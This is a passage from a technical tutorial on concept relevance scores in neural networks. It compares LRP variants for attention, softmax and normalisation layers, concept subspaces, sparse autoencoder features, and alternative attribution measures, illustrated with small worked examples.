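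sum over the inputs = relevance at layer l − relevance absorbed below l

sum of all concepts at layer l = logit − relevance absorbed above l

The absorbed amount includes all the relevance that biases and ε absorb, and it can be negative, as with the bias of −3. If relevance is lost above the layer, the concept scores do not add up to the logit, but each concept's two sums still agree. The two sums disagree if relevance is lost below the layer.

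The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose A computed x1 + 3, which is still 4 for the input x1 = 1. Its relevance at the hidden layer would still be 4, but only 1 of that would reach x1, and the other 3 would go to the bias. All of B's relevance of 2 would reach the inputs. A would therefore rank above B at the hidden layer (4 to 2) but below it at the inputs (1 to 2).

Both results are true of this network. A's activation contributes 4 points to the output, but 3 of them would be there for any input where x1 is not too negative. The layer sum measures the unit's contribution, while the input sum measures the part of that contribution that the rules trace back to the particular image.

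Achtibat and colleagues sum relevance over the input units, assuming that it is conserved below the mask. Where biases or ε prevent this, the layer sum is a safer measure of a concept's contribution, because it is taken before any relevance is lost in the layers below. The gap between the two sums is likely to be larger for concepts in high layers, because their relevance passes through more layers before reaching the input.

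### Attention combines two activations by multiplication

A transformer represents each token (in an image model, a patch of the image) by a list of numbers, and attention allows each token to take in information from the others. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's new content is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values in the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key, this is

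A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

O = A V

The proof of conservation assumed fixed weights, but both factors in the product A V depend on the input. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8, and their product, 4, has a relevance of 4. The ordinary rule gives all 4 to the attention weight if we treat the value as a fixed weight, and all 4 to the value if we treat the attention weight as fixed. Applying the rule to both factors therefore doubles the total relevance to 8.

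AttnLRP gives each factor half, so each receives 2. The paper derives this split from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method starts with both factors at zero, restores them one at a time, and averages what each factor adds over the possible orders. The first factor restored adds nothing because the other is still zero, and the second adds the full 4, so each adds 2 on average. For the full matrix product, AttnLRP first divides each output among its terms A_ji · V_ip in proportion to their size, and then splits each term's share equally between its two factors.

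CP-LRP, an earlier method proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants, so the value receives all 4 points and the attention weight receives none. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that CP-LRP needs no rule for the softmax, because no relevance enters it.

Both methods conserve relevance in this product, but they give different concept scores. CP-LRP gives a concept in the value 4 points, while AttnLRP gives it 2. CP-LRP always gives a score of zero to a concept that affects the output only by directing attention, through the queries or keys. That zero results from the choice of rule and isn't evidence that the concept was unimportant.

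### The softmax absorbs relevance

For the softmax itself, AttnLRP uses the rule

R_i = x_i · (R'_i − s_i · Σ_j R'_j)

where x_i is input i, s_i is the corresponding output and R'_i is the relevance of that output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives it by multiplying each input by the derivative of what follows. Raising x_i increases s_i and lowers all the other outputs, since they must still add up to 1. The term R'_i comes from the increase, and the sum comes from the shift in the weights as a whole.

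These input relevances usually do not add up to the total relevance of the softmax outputs. For example, inputs of 1.10 and 0 give softmax outputs of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first output has a relevance of 2 and the second has none, the first input receives 1.10 × (2 − 0.75 × 2) ≈ 0.55. The second input receives zero because its value is zero. The remaining 1.45 goes to an implicit bias.

The AttnLRP paper defends not strictly conserving relevance at the softmax because a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. With N inputs, each output is then 1/N, just as a unit with a bias can have a positive total without any input. Ali and colleagues had argued for strict conservation. Other methods achieve it by dividing the implicit bias among the inputs or by passing each output's relevance directly to the input with the same index.

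Strict conservation can cause numerical problems, however. If the implicit bias in the example were divided equally, the second input would receive about 0.73 points although its value is zero. The next step of the backward pass would then divide by that zero, or by the tiny ε in its place. When a language model answered a question about a 1922 Everest expedition, AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave relevances between −4 and 4. Dividing the bias equally or passing relevance straight through gave values on the order of 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

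AttnLRP's rule has another weakness that matters for concept scores. Adding 10 to both inputs does not change the forward pass, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. But the rule would then assign the two inputs relevances of about 5.55 and −5 instead of 0.55 and 0, although the sum would still be 0.55. The total over all the softmax's inputs is therefore more trustworthy than the share of any one of them.

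In Nishankar and colleagues' tests on vision transformers, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP retained 0.82. Yet they also describe AttnLRP's rules as preserving conservation. The disagreement partly depends on whether one counts relevance in an implicit bias as preserved. That relevance does not reach the input units, so a sum over the inputs is too small either way.

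The rule that loses more relevance often ranks the inputs better. The 2024 AttnLRP paper tested this by replacing tokens or image regions, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. A wider gap between the model's confidence curves for the two orders means a better ranking.

| Model and task | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
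| ViT-B-16, image classification, both with the γ rule | 6.06 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP perform almost equally on the vision transformer, and the paper recommends bypassing the softmax there if speed matters. They differed most on a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, a language model with additional softmax functions outside its attention layers. The token that AttnLRP ranked most relevant was in the correct answer in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. The tests used models from 2023 and earlier and covered input tokens, not hidden concepts. They show that a method can order inputs well without fully accounting for the logit.

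### Layer normalisation and totals of zero

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread. Unlike batch normalisation after training, it computes this spread anew for every input, so one cannot merge it into a neighbouring layer. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root of the mean square:

y_i = x_i / g(x), with g(x) = √((1/N) · Σ_k x_k²)

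If we double all the inputs, g doubles as well and the output does not change. A function with this property has no response to scaling, which means that

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = 0

The products of inputs and ordinary derivatives therefore always sum to zero at such a layer, however large the logit is. For example, inputs of 1 and 7 give g = √(50/2) = 5 and outputs of 0.2 and 1.4. If the logit is 5 · y1 + 5 · y2 = 8, the ordinary derivatives give relevances of 0.84 and −0.84.

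In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator, so the total is not exactly zero. Achtibat and colleagues cite a result by Ali and colleagues that the implicit bias at a layer normalisation absorbs the fraction Var / (Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is the small constant. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance passes through the layer.

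The solution is to treat the divisor g(x) as a constant. In the example, the inputs then receive 1 and 7, which add up to the logit of 8. CP-LRP and AttnLRP both use this rule, and the AttnLRP paper derives it by approximating the function around zero instead of around the actual input. A concept that makes a token's numbers larger also increases the divisor and so weakens every other concept in that token. The rule restores conservation by leaving this effect out of the score.

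A library can implement these rules without a new backward pass. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the library only has to change the derivatives of products, normalisation layers and activation functions, then multiply each activation by the resulting derivative. Linear layers stay as they are.

### Positional encodings receive relevance too

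Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector P_i to each token's embedding E_i, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input. The first layer receives the sum, E_i + P_i. If a component of this sum has a relevance of 8, and the embedding contributes 3 to its value and the position vector 1, the proportional rule gives 6 to the token and 2 to its position.

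In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that a method violates conservation if it ignores the position's share of the relevance. They treat each token and its position together as the input, and pass relevance to the position vector using the proportional rule with ε. The same rule works for learned position vectors and for the fixed sine and cosine values of the original transformer.

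Many current language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Because this adds no position vector at the input, Bakish and colleagues collect positional relevance separately in each layer. They build on AttnLRP's rule for products and give the rotation half the relevance of both the rotated query and the rotated key. CP-LRP could not supply this relevance because it passes none to queries and keys.

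They tested the resulting method, PA-LRP, by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. For LLaMa 2-7B on film reviews, their main measure rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with PA-LRP when tokens were added. For LLaMa 3-8B on multiple-choice questions, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377, but for predicting the next word only from 0.559 to 0.562. The relevance of positions alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on the film reviews (0.771) and better on the multiple-choice questions (0.374). On vision transformers, PA-LRP was better at identifying unimportant regions, but in half of the comparisons it was slightly worse at identifying important ones.

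These gains are mostly small and concern the ranking of the inputs, not the accuracy of the total. PA-LRP also drops negative contributions from its final token scores because doing so improved the results. These scores therefore do not sum to the logit, even if the propagation rules conserve relevance. Computing a concept score would require summing the signed relevances of embeddings and positions before the negative contributions are dropped.

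### Newer architectures and checking the total

A new type of layer can require a new rule, which some recent work tries to avoid by defining rules for simpler operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) assigns rules to the elementary tensor operations that make up a layer. Nishankar and colleagues reduce the attention layers of many vision transformers to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangements of numbers. Each has a rule that conserves relevance, apart from the effects of biases and ε, and so does any combination of the four, by the same argument that applies to chained layers. Their method, HiLRP, treats attention as CP-LRP does.

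Their 2026 preprint shows how badly a total can fail when rules are missing. They applied AttnLRP to five vision transformers with some operations it has no rules for, so those operations used ordinary derivatives instead. For 100 images, they compared the sum of relevance over the pixels with the logit. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the relevance had reached the pixels.

| Network | AttnLRP without added rules | HiLRP |
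|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zero sums are expected from normalisation layers with ordinary derivatives. The heatmaps would not have revealed the problem, because the pixel with the highest AttnLRP relevance lay on the correct object in 80% to 98% of the images, depending on the network. A map whose values add up to zero still has a most relevant pixel, so testing where that pixel lies does not show whether a concept score is valid.

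HiLRP avoids totals of zero, but on EfficientViT-B1 only 13% of the logit reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues report that relevance is exact at the token level, within the operations their proofs cover, and attribute the loss to the γ rule in the first layers. This explanation is incomplete because, as they also note, the shares in the γ rule add up to 1 for every value of γ. Biases in these layers are a plausible further cause. Whatever the cause, concepts may lose different fractions of their relevance, so dividing every input sum by 0.13 would not reliably restore the scores.

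Checking for such losses takes little extra computation. HiLRP's software records the ratio of total relevance to the logit at several depths during the same backward pass. It also stops with an error if a normalisation layer is not using its special rule, because some layers in a widely used model library bypass the replacement without warning. For a concept score, the ratio at the concept's own layer matters most. If it is close to 1 there and falls only in layers nearer the input, the layer sum is still a valid share of the logit, even though the sum over the pixels is not.

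## Choosing which units count as a concept

The score measures only the contribution of the units the user selected, even if no relevance is lost along the way. In most of the examples so far, each concept was a single channel. A user could also select a group of channels, or a direction that mixes several channels, and each choice divides the same logit differently.

### Groups of channels

A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so grouping requires no new calculation. But it can change a ranking. Suppose the small network computed A twice, in two identical units that each feed the output with weight 0.5. The output would still be 6, but each copy would score 2, the same as B. Ranking single channels therefore underrates a concept that the network spreads over several of them. Adding the two copies' scores restores A's score of 4.

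Channels are rarely exact copies of each other, so someone has to decide which ones belong together. To compare two channels, Achtibat and colleagues collect the example images that best represent each one, then compute how closely the channels' activation maps match on those images. In a late layer of VGG-16, this method gave a cluster of channels whose example images show typewriter keys, laptop keyboards, remote controls, telephone dials and, less expectedly, roofing shingles photographed at an angle. A person might well merge these channels into one "button" concept.

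Four channels in this cluster, 7, 94, 357 and 446, responded partly to the same places in a photograph. The first three are the button and keyboard channels that served earlier as an example of negative scores, and the fourth received hardly any relevance for either class:

| Channel | Typical examples | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
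| 94 | Round buttons | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Merging the four channels would partly cancel their positive and negative scores, so the group's score would not show that the network used the difference between round buttons and keyboards to tell the two classes apart. Channel 446 was also highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard", so it is not redundant. Similar activations are therefore a weak reason to merge channels. It is safer to check first that their relevance scores also have the same sign, and for more than one class.

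### Channels with several meanings

The opposite problem arises when one channel responds to unrelated things. Channel 361 in another layer of VGG-16 was among the most relevant channels for a photograph of a safe, where it responded to the white letters of a watermark. When Achtibat and colleagues searched for other classes in which the channel was relevant, they found that it responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but also to puma whiskers and spider web threads.

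All of these are thin white strokes, and the channel's score measures what such strokes contributed. A user who named the channel "watermark" after seeing the safe would conclude that the network recognises pumas by their watermarks. If a photograph of a spider web also had a watermark, the score would combine the contributions of both. Regional scores could separate them only if the watermark and the web were in different places.

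Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, likewise doubt that each channel represents a separate, understandable concept. A network can also represent a concept as a direction in the layer, which is a particular combination of activations across many channels.

### Rotating the hidden layer

The activations of A and B in the small network, 4 and 1, can be read as the coordinates of a point. Someone else could describe the same point with axes rotated by 45 degrees. The new axes measure the sum S and the difference D of the two activations, each divided by √2 to keep lengths the same:

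h_S = (h_A + h_B) / √2 = 5/√2

h_D = (h_A − h_B) / √2 = 3/√2

Rewriting the output f = h_A + 2·h_B in these terms gives

f = (3/√2) · h_S − (1/√2) · h_D = 7.5 − 1.5 = 6

The network computes the same prediction from the same activations, and the scores still add up to 6. But instead of two concepts that both support the output, there is now one that supports it strongly and one that opposes it. The maps change as well:

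| Concept | Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| S | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Each pair of maps adds up to the ordinary heatmap, which is 0 for x1 and 6 for x2. We therefore can't use the heatmap or conservation to determine which pair is right.

Other angles give other scores. If a is the list of activations and c lists how strongly the output responds to each of them, a single direction can have any score between

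(a · c − |a||c|) / 2 and (a · c + |a||c|) / 2

Here a is (4, 1) and c is (1, 2), so the limits are about −1.61 and 7.61. Someone who wanted a high-scoring concept could always find one by rotating the axes.

One argument for keeping the original axes is that a ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the network treats these axes differently from rotated ones. This makes channels a natural starting point in a ReLU layer, but some, such as channel 361, don't have a single meaning.

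### Inserting a change of basis

To compute scores for directions in a large network, one can insert an extra layer that rotates the activations and immediately rotates them back. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, call this a virtual layer. Its matrix U has axes of length 1 at right angles to each other, so its transpose Uᵀ is also its inverse:

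h = Uᵀ a

a' = U h = U Uᵀ a = a

The layers above receive the same activations as before, so the prediction does not change. But the backward pass now goes through h, where we can read the relevance of each new axis.

U consists of blocks U_k, one per concept. A block with one column is a direction, and a block with several columns is a subspace, which contains every combination of its directions. If LRP has assigned the relevance R_j to activation a_j, the proportional rule gives concept k

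R_k = (U_kᵀ a) · (U_kᵀ c), with c_j = R_j / a_j

The first factor measures how strongly the concept is present, and the second measures how the output responds to it. For S, their product is (5/√2) · (3/√2) = 7.5. The method requires that inactive units receive no relevance, and it sets c_j to zero for them. Since U Uᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, the scores of all blocks add up to a · c, the total relevance of the layer.

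A subspace's score doesn't depend on the axes chosen inside it. S and D score 7.5 and −1.5, and A and B score 4 and 2, but each pair sums to 6, the score of the plane that contains them. Larger subspaces avoid some of the arbitrariness of single directions, but they give less detail. In the extreme case, one concept covers the whole layer and its score is the whole logit.

### Searching for relevant subspaces

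Chormai and colleagues proposed two ways of choosing U. The first, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of images, usually of one class. It extends principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations are largest or vary most. A direction can have large activations even if it hardly affects the output, and PRCA accounts for this through c. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of the average of a cᵀ + c aᵀ.

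For the single input of the small network, PRCA would select the direction exactly halfway between a and c, at an angle of 38.7 degrees. That direction would have the maximum score of 7.61, and the rest of the layer would score −1.61. Because PRCA selects the direction that maximizes the score, the high score isn't independent evidence that the direction is meaningful.

The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several subspaces at once. Its objective favours subspaces that are highly relevant on some images and divisions in which all subspaces receive a similar amount of positive relevance overall. For VGG-16 and the class "basketball", four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Because the objective favours balanced divisions, roughly equal average scores for these four would partly reflect the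 objective and not only the network.

To test both methods, Chormai and colleagues removed patches from images in order of relevance and measured how quickly the output fell. A smaller area under the curve means that the map found the important patches sooner. For the DRSA test, they removed patches from all four concept maps in parallel. These are the results for one version of VGG-16 with LRP, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes:

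| Test | How the concepts were chosen | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Random | 9.28 |
| | PCA | 7.92 |
| | Most relevant channel | 7.67 |
| | PRCA | 5.36 |
| Four subspaces | Random | 4.07 |
| | Channels grouped by labelled concept | 3.36 |
| | DRSA without the output's response | 3.20 |
| | DRSA | 2.81 |

A single PRCA direction did far better than the most relevant single channel, and slightly better than the ordinary heatmap (5.97). Chormai and colleagues attribute this to negative signals in the full layer that conceal mildly relevant features. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a ResNet trained to recognise places, PRCA scored 3.80 and the best channel 3.98, a difference well within the error bars.

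In the second test, even a random division into four parts did better than the ordinary heatmap, so results are comparable only between divisions with the same number of parts. The 2022 tests also assess where the maps place relevance, and a method can pass them even if its scores are too large or too small.

### Concepts that are not at right angles

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that it is a mistake to require concepts to be at right angles to each other, because nothing in training forces a network to represent them that way. A dog's head and fur, for instance, may have similar but distinct representations.

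MCD collects activation vectors from many positions in many images and expresses each one as a combination of as few others as possible. It clusters vectors that can be built from each other, then uses PCA to find the main directions of each cluster. Each cluster's directions span a subspace, and these subspaces can be at any angle to each other. Everything outside them goes into a remainder, which gets its own score.

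The method optimises how well a few subspaces describe the activations, whereas PRCA and DRSA optimise relevance. It computes scores in the last hidden layer, which is followed only by averaging over positions and a linear classifier. A concept's score is its part of the averaged activations multiplied by the classifier's weights. The scores, including the remainder's, add up to the logit minus its bias.

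Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until these covered half of the squared length of a class's weight vector. For a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, this took the following numbers on average:

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| MCD with k-means, a simpler clustering method | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA, single directions | 146.7 | 1 |

MCD groups directions into fewer concepts but does not need fewer directions, since 4.8 concepts with 44.2 dimensions each have about 212 dimensions in total. Five concepts are still easier to read than 147. The remainder also matters, because half of the weight vector may still lie in it. In an explanation of a photograph of a police van, the remainder mostly covered the background and was the only part that counted against the class.

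When Vielhaben and colleagues forced the subspaces to be at right angles, accuracy fell after they removed one concept's region from the images, then hardly changed as they removed others. On a picture of a golden retriever, the constrained versions did not separate the head from the fur. These results are evidence against the particular constraint they used, which rotated each subspace away from those already chosen, so the earlier ones kept whatever the concepts shared. They are weaker evidence against DRSA, which adjusts all its subspaces together and found four distinct ones for "basketball".

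When concept directions are not at right angles, a concept's score also depends on the directions chosen for the other concepts. In the small network, suppose we keep A's direction at (1, 0) but change B's to (1, 1). The activations (4, 1) are then 3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1), and the scores are 3 and 3. A's score drops from 4 to 3, although its direction is the same, because B now accounts for part of A's activation. With right angles, R_k depends only on U_k, so dividing the rest of the layer differently does not change it. A report of scores for overlapping concepts should therefore include the full list of concepts.

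### Concepts labelled in advance

All these methods find concepts first and leave people to name them, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts with concepts that people have already labelled, such as "yellow" or "pointed wings". The first part of the model predicts these concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the class from those predictions alone, so the division into concepts is built into the network.

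In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring a concept's importance by its proportion of the relevance. They trained models on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and used LRP to pass the class output back to the concepts. For a correctly classified Baltimore oriole, the leading concepts were white upper parts (6.04%), yellow as the main colour (5.83%) and a multicoloured tail (5.39%). Since 38 concepts contributed, an equal share would have been about 2.6%. As in the VGG-16 example with the tabby cat, even the top concept accounted for only a small part of the prediction.

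A concept unit's name may not describe what the unit detects. When Furby and colleagues traced relevance from the concepts back to the pixels, it spread over the whole bird, often with a peak at the eyes, whichever body part the concept described. The most relevant pixel was typically about 100 pixels from the labelled part, in images 299 pixels wide. Yet this model predicted 96.85% of the concept labels correctly. One likely reason is that the dataset gives all birds of a species the same labels, even male and female mallards, which look different. A network can then infer "white upper parts" from any sign of the species. The 6.04% is the contribution of the unit trained to predict this label, so we cannot conclude that white feathers contributed that much.

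The sign of the relevance can also mislead. In two of the four models, concepts predicted as absent often received positive relevance, and concepts predicted as present received negative relevance. Furby and colleagues do not determine the cause. In one of the two models, the concept values could be negative, and a negative value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution.

### Sparse autoencoder features

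A rotation gives at most as many separate directions as the layer has channels. If a network represents more concepts than that, some concepts have to share directions. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning many more directions, called features, of which only a few are active for any one input. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a family of models that compare images with text. Each autoencoder had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active at a time.

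An autoencoder describes a layer's activations x as

x = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + ε(x)

where v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its activation, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The original network uses all of x, so b and ε(x) affect the output too. To get scores that add up to the logit, one has to multiply each term by the output's response c, including the last two.

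A small error can have a large score. Suppose an autoencoder describes the small network's activations (4, 1) with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), no constant, and activations of 3.5 and 0.5. This gives (4, 0.5), so the error is (0, 0.5):

| | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (3.5, 0) | 3.5 |
| Feature 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Error | (0, 0.5) | 1 |

The error makes up 1.5% of the squared length of the activations but 17% of the logit, because the output responds twice as strongly to B as to A. Leaving out the error and dividing by the features' total of 5 would raise the first feature's share from 58% to 70%. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features account for the prediction, and the error's share has to be computed for each input.

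Dreyer and colleagues score each feature by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the output. The score estimates how much the output would change without the feature, but it does not divide the output into shares. CLIP's output is a cosine similarity, which does not change when all its inputs grow by the same factor, and a normalisation layer comes before it. If that layer's bias is negligible, the scores of all features, the constant and the error add up to zero, as they do for any normalisation layer with ordinary derivatives. The scores can still rank features, and Dreyer and colleagues used them to find hundreds of unexpected features, many linked to words with two meanings or to text visible in the image.

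FaCT removes the error differently, by passing the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer in place of the original activations, so nothing outside the features can affect the output. The network's other layers have no biases and act as a weighted sum for any given input. The feature scores therefore add up exactly to the logit. In one example, a "yellow" feature in an early layer contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

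In the small network, the same replacement would lower the output from 6 to 5, with scores of 3.5 and 1.5. These scores are exact only for the new network and don't explain the old one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues present FaCT as a model to use in its own right and report that its accuracy on ImageNet remains competitive. Someone who needs to explain an existing network still has to report the error.

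Minimizing the error is not a solution either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Some reconstructed the data better than an autoencoder built from the true features, even though their own features mixed several true ones. With such features, the error's share could be close to zero while each score combined several concepts, as with channel 361.

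How a concept is divided among features also depends on chance. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared autoencoders with different random seeds, which set the starting point of training. Matching one autoencoder's features to another's mostly required combining several features. When a pair differed in the order of the training data instead, most features had a single counterpart. A concept with one high score in one autoencoder may therefore have several lower scores in another, just as A's 4 points became 2 and 2 when the small network computed it twice. Training a second autoencoder with a different seed directly tests whether a feature keeps its rank.

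## Comparing the score with other measures and with removal

LRP is only one way to score a concept once a user has decided which units belong to it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat concept scoring as a more general form of attribution. The concept activations replace the pixels, and the layers above them replace the whole network. Any method that scores pixels can then score concepts too, but the methods often give conflicting results.

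### Several measures on one network

The version of the small network with a bias is enough to show the differences. Its hidden units have the activations h_A = 4 and h_B = 1, and its output is

f = ReLU(h_A + 2·h_B − 3) = ReLU(4 + 2 − 3) = 3

The simplest measure is the activation itself, which is 4 for A and 1 for B. It doesn't reflect how the layers above use a unit. Gradient times activation corrects for this by multiplying each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it. The derivatives are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the products are 4 and 2.

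A unit's removal effect is how much the output falls when we set that unit to zero. Without A, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the output is 0, so A's effect is 3. Without B, the output is 4 − 3 = 1, so B's effect is 2.

To compute the Shapley value, which AttnLRP also uses in attention, we again restore the units in each possible order and average what each unit adds. A adds 1 if we restore it first and 3 if we restore it after B, so its average is 2. B adds 0 if we restore it first and 2 if we restore it after A, so its average is 1.

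Conductance is the closest relative of the concept score, because it also sums over the inputs what flows through a hidden unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, built it on integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients along the way. The conductance of a hidden unit y is

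Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the derivatives are those at the current point on the line. With a baseline of zero, the total before the final ReLU is 6α − 3, which is positive only in the second half of the path. The first half therefore adds nothing. For A, the flow is 1 from x1 and 1 from x2, which makes 2. For B it is −1 from x1 and 2 from x2, which makes 1. These are exactly half the values in the CRP maps for the network without a bias.

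| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | 4 | 2 | 6, and −3 for the bias |
| LRP, bias left out | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Removal effect | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Conductance | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every measure ranks A first, but the ratio of A to B ranges from 4:1 for activation to 3:2 for removal. The removal effects add up to more than the output because the total gets well past the threshold of 3 only when A and B are both present, and each removal effect includes the part of the output that depends on both.

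Shapley values, conductance and LRP without the bias agree in this example, but not in general. With a bias of −1, the output is 5. The Shapley values become 3.5 and 1.5, while conductance and LRP without the bias both give about 3.33 and 1.67. These last two still agree because both activations grow in proportion to α. If the hidden units had their own biases, they would switch on at different points along the path, and conductance and LRP would generally differ too.

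Like the concept score, conductance can be computed at the hidden layer, without a separate term for every input. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that total conductance is equivalent to path integrated gradients. By the chain rule, the sum over the inputs is the rate at which the unit changes along the path. In the example, A grows at a rate of 4, and the derivative of the output with respect to A is 1 for half of the path, so A's conductance is 4 × 1 × ½ = 2.

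### Contribution and sensitivity

Ranking the concepts by derivative alone puts B first, because its derivative is 2 and A's is 1. The derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a concept became slightly stronger. B has twice A's effect per unit of activation, but its activation on this input is only a quarter of A's. The output may be very sensitive to a concept that is absent from the image and therefore contributes nothing to the prediction.

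TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors, is a sensitivity method. It represents a concept by a direction v in a hidden layer, learned from labelled examples, and measures

S = ∇f · v / |v|

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's activations. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, show that this score depends on the scale on which the layer stores a concept. In their example, the output is 0.1·c0 + c1, so it is ten times as sensitive to c1 as to c0. If the hidden layer stores c0 divided by 100, S is 10 for c0 and 1 for c1, which reverses the order. Dividing by |v|² instead gives the correct 0.1 and 1. In practice, the choice made little difference in the networks they tested.

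Their own method is meant mainly for concepts that no single direction can represent. It trains a second network g to predict the concept and combines the gradients of both networks. For one concept, this gives

CG = (∇g · ∇f) / |∇g|²

The formula considers the smallest change in the layer that alters the concept, and leaves everything else as it was.

Sensitivity to several concepts also depends on whether one scores them separately or together. Bai and colleagues consider an output x0 + x1 with the concepts c0 = x0 and c1 = x0 + 0.1·x1. Scored separately, both concepts are important, with values of 1 and about 1.09. Scored together, they get −9 and 10, because raising c0 by 1 while keeping c1 fixed means lowering x1 by 10. Separate scores agreed better with human labels in their experiments. A concept's relevance score similarly depends on the other concepts when their directions overlap,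 but a single channel's score does not depend on how one groups the other channels.

### When LRP equals gradient times activation

Multiplying sensitivity by the amount of a concept gives gradient times activation, which in the example equals the LRP score with the bias in the denominator. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains when the two are the same. One can compute LRP with the ε rule like an ordinary gradient, but using the ratio σ(z)/z in place of the derivative of each activation function σ. The ratio and the derivative are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one. For the tanh function at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07, so the two methods give different scores.

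*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) state the equality as a theorem for the ε rule in ReLU networks. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a larger ε weakens the gradient at every active unit, so the equality holds exactly only if ε is zero. It also requires the denominator to include the bias.

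The γ, z⁺ and flat rules break the equality, and how much this changes a concept score depends on the layer. VGG-16 has only pooling and a few fully connected layers above its last convolutional layer, and these usually use the ε rule. Concept scores at the last convolutional layer are therefore almost the same as gradient times activation. At lower layers, the two can differ considerably.

The equality also means that, under the plain rule, the LRP score compares the concept's activation with zero, even though the user does not choose a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework* describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a linear approximation of the change from a baseline of zero.

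### Activation is a poor substitute

Activations are available after the forward pass, but they are not enough to rank concepts by relevance. Achtibat and colleagues compared activation and relevance in a middle layer of a ResNet. Across the neurons of one channel, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of 0.111. For a single, strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547. Higher activation thus tended to come with higher relevance, but activation left most of the variation in relevance unexplained.

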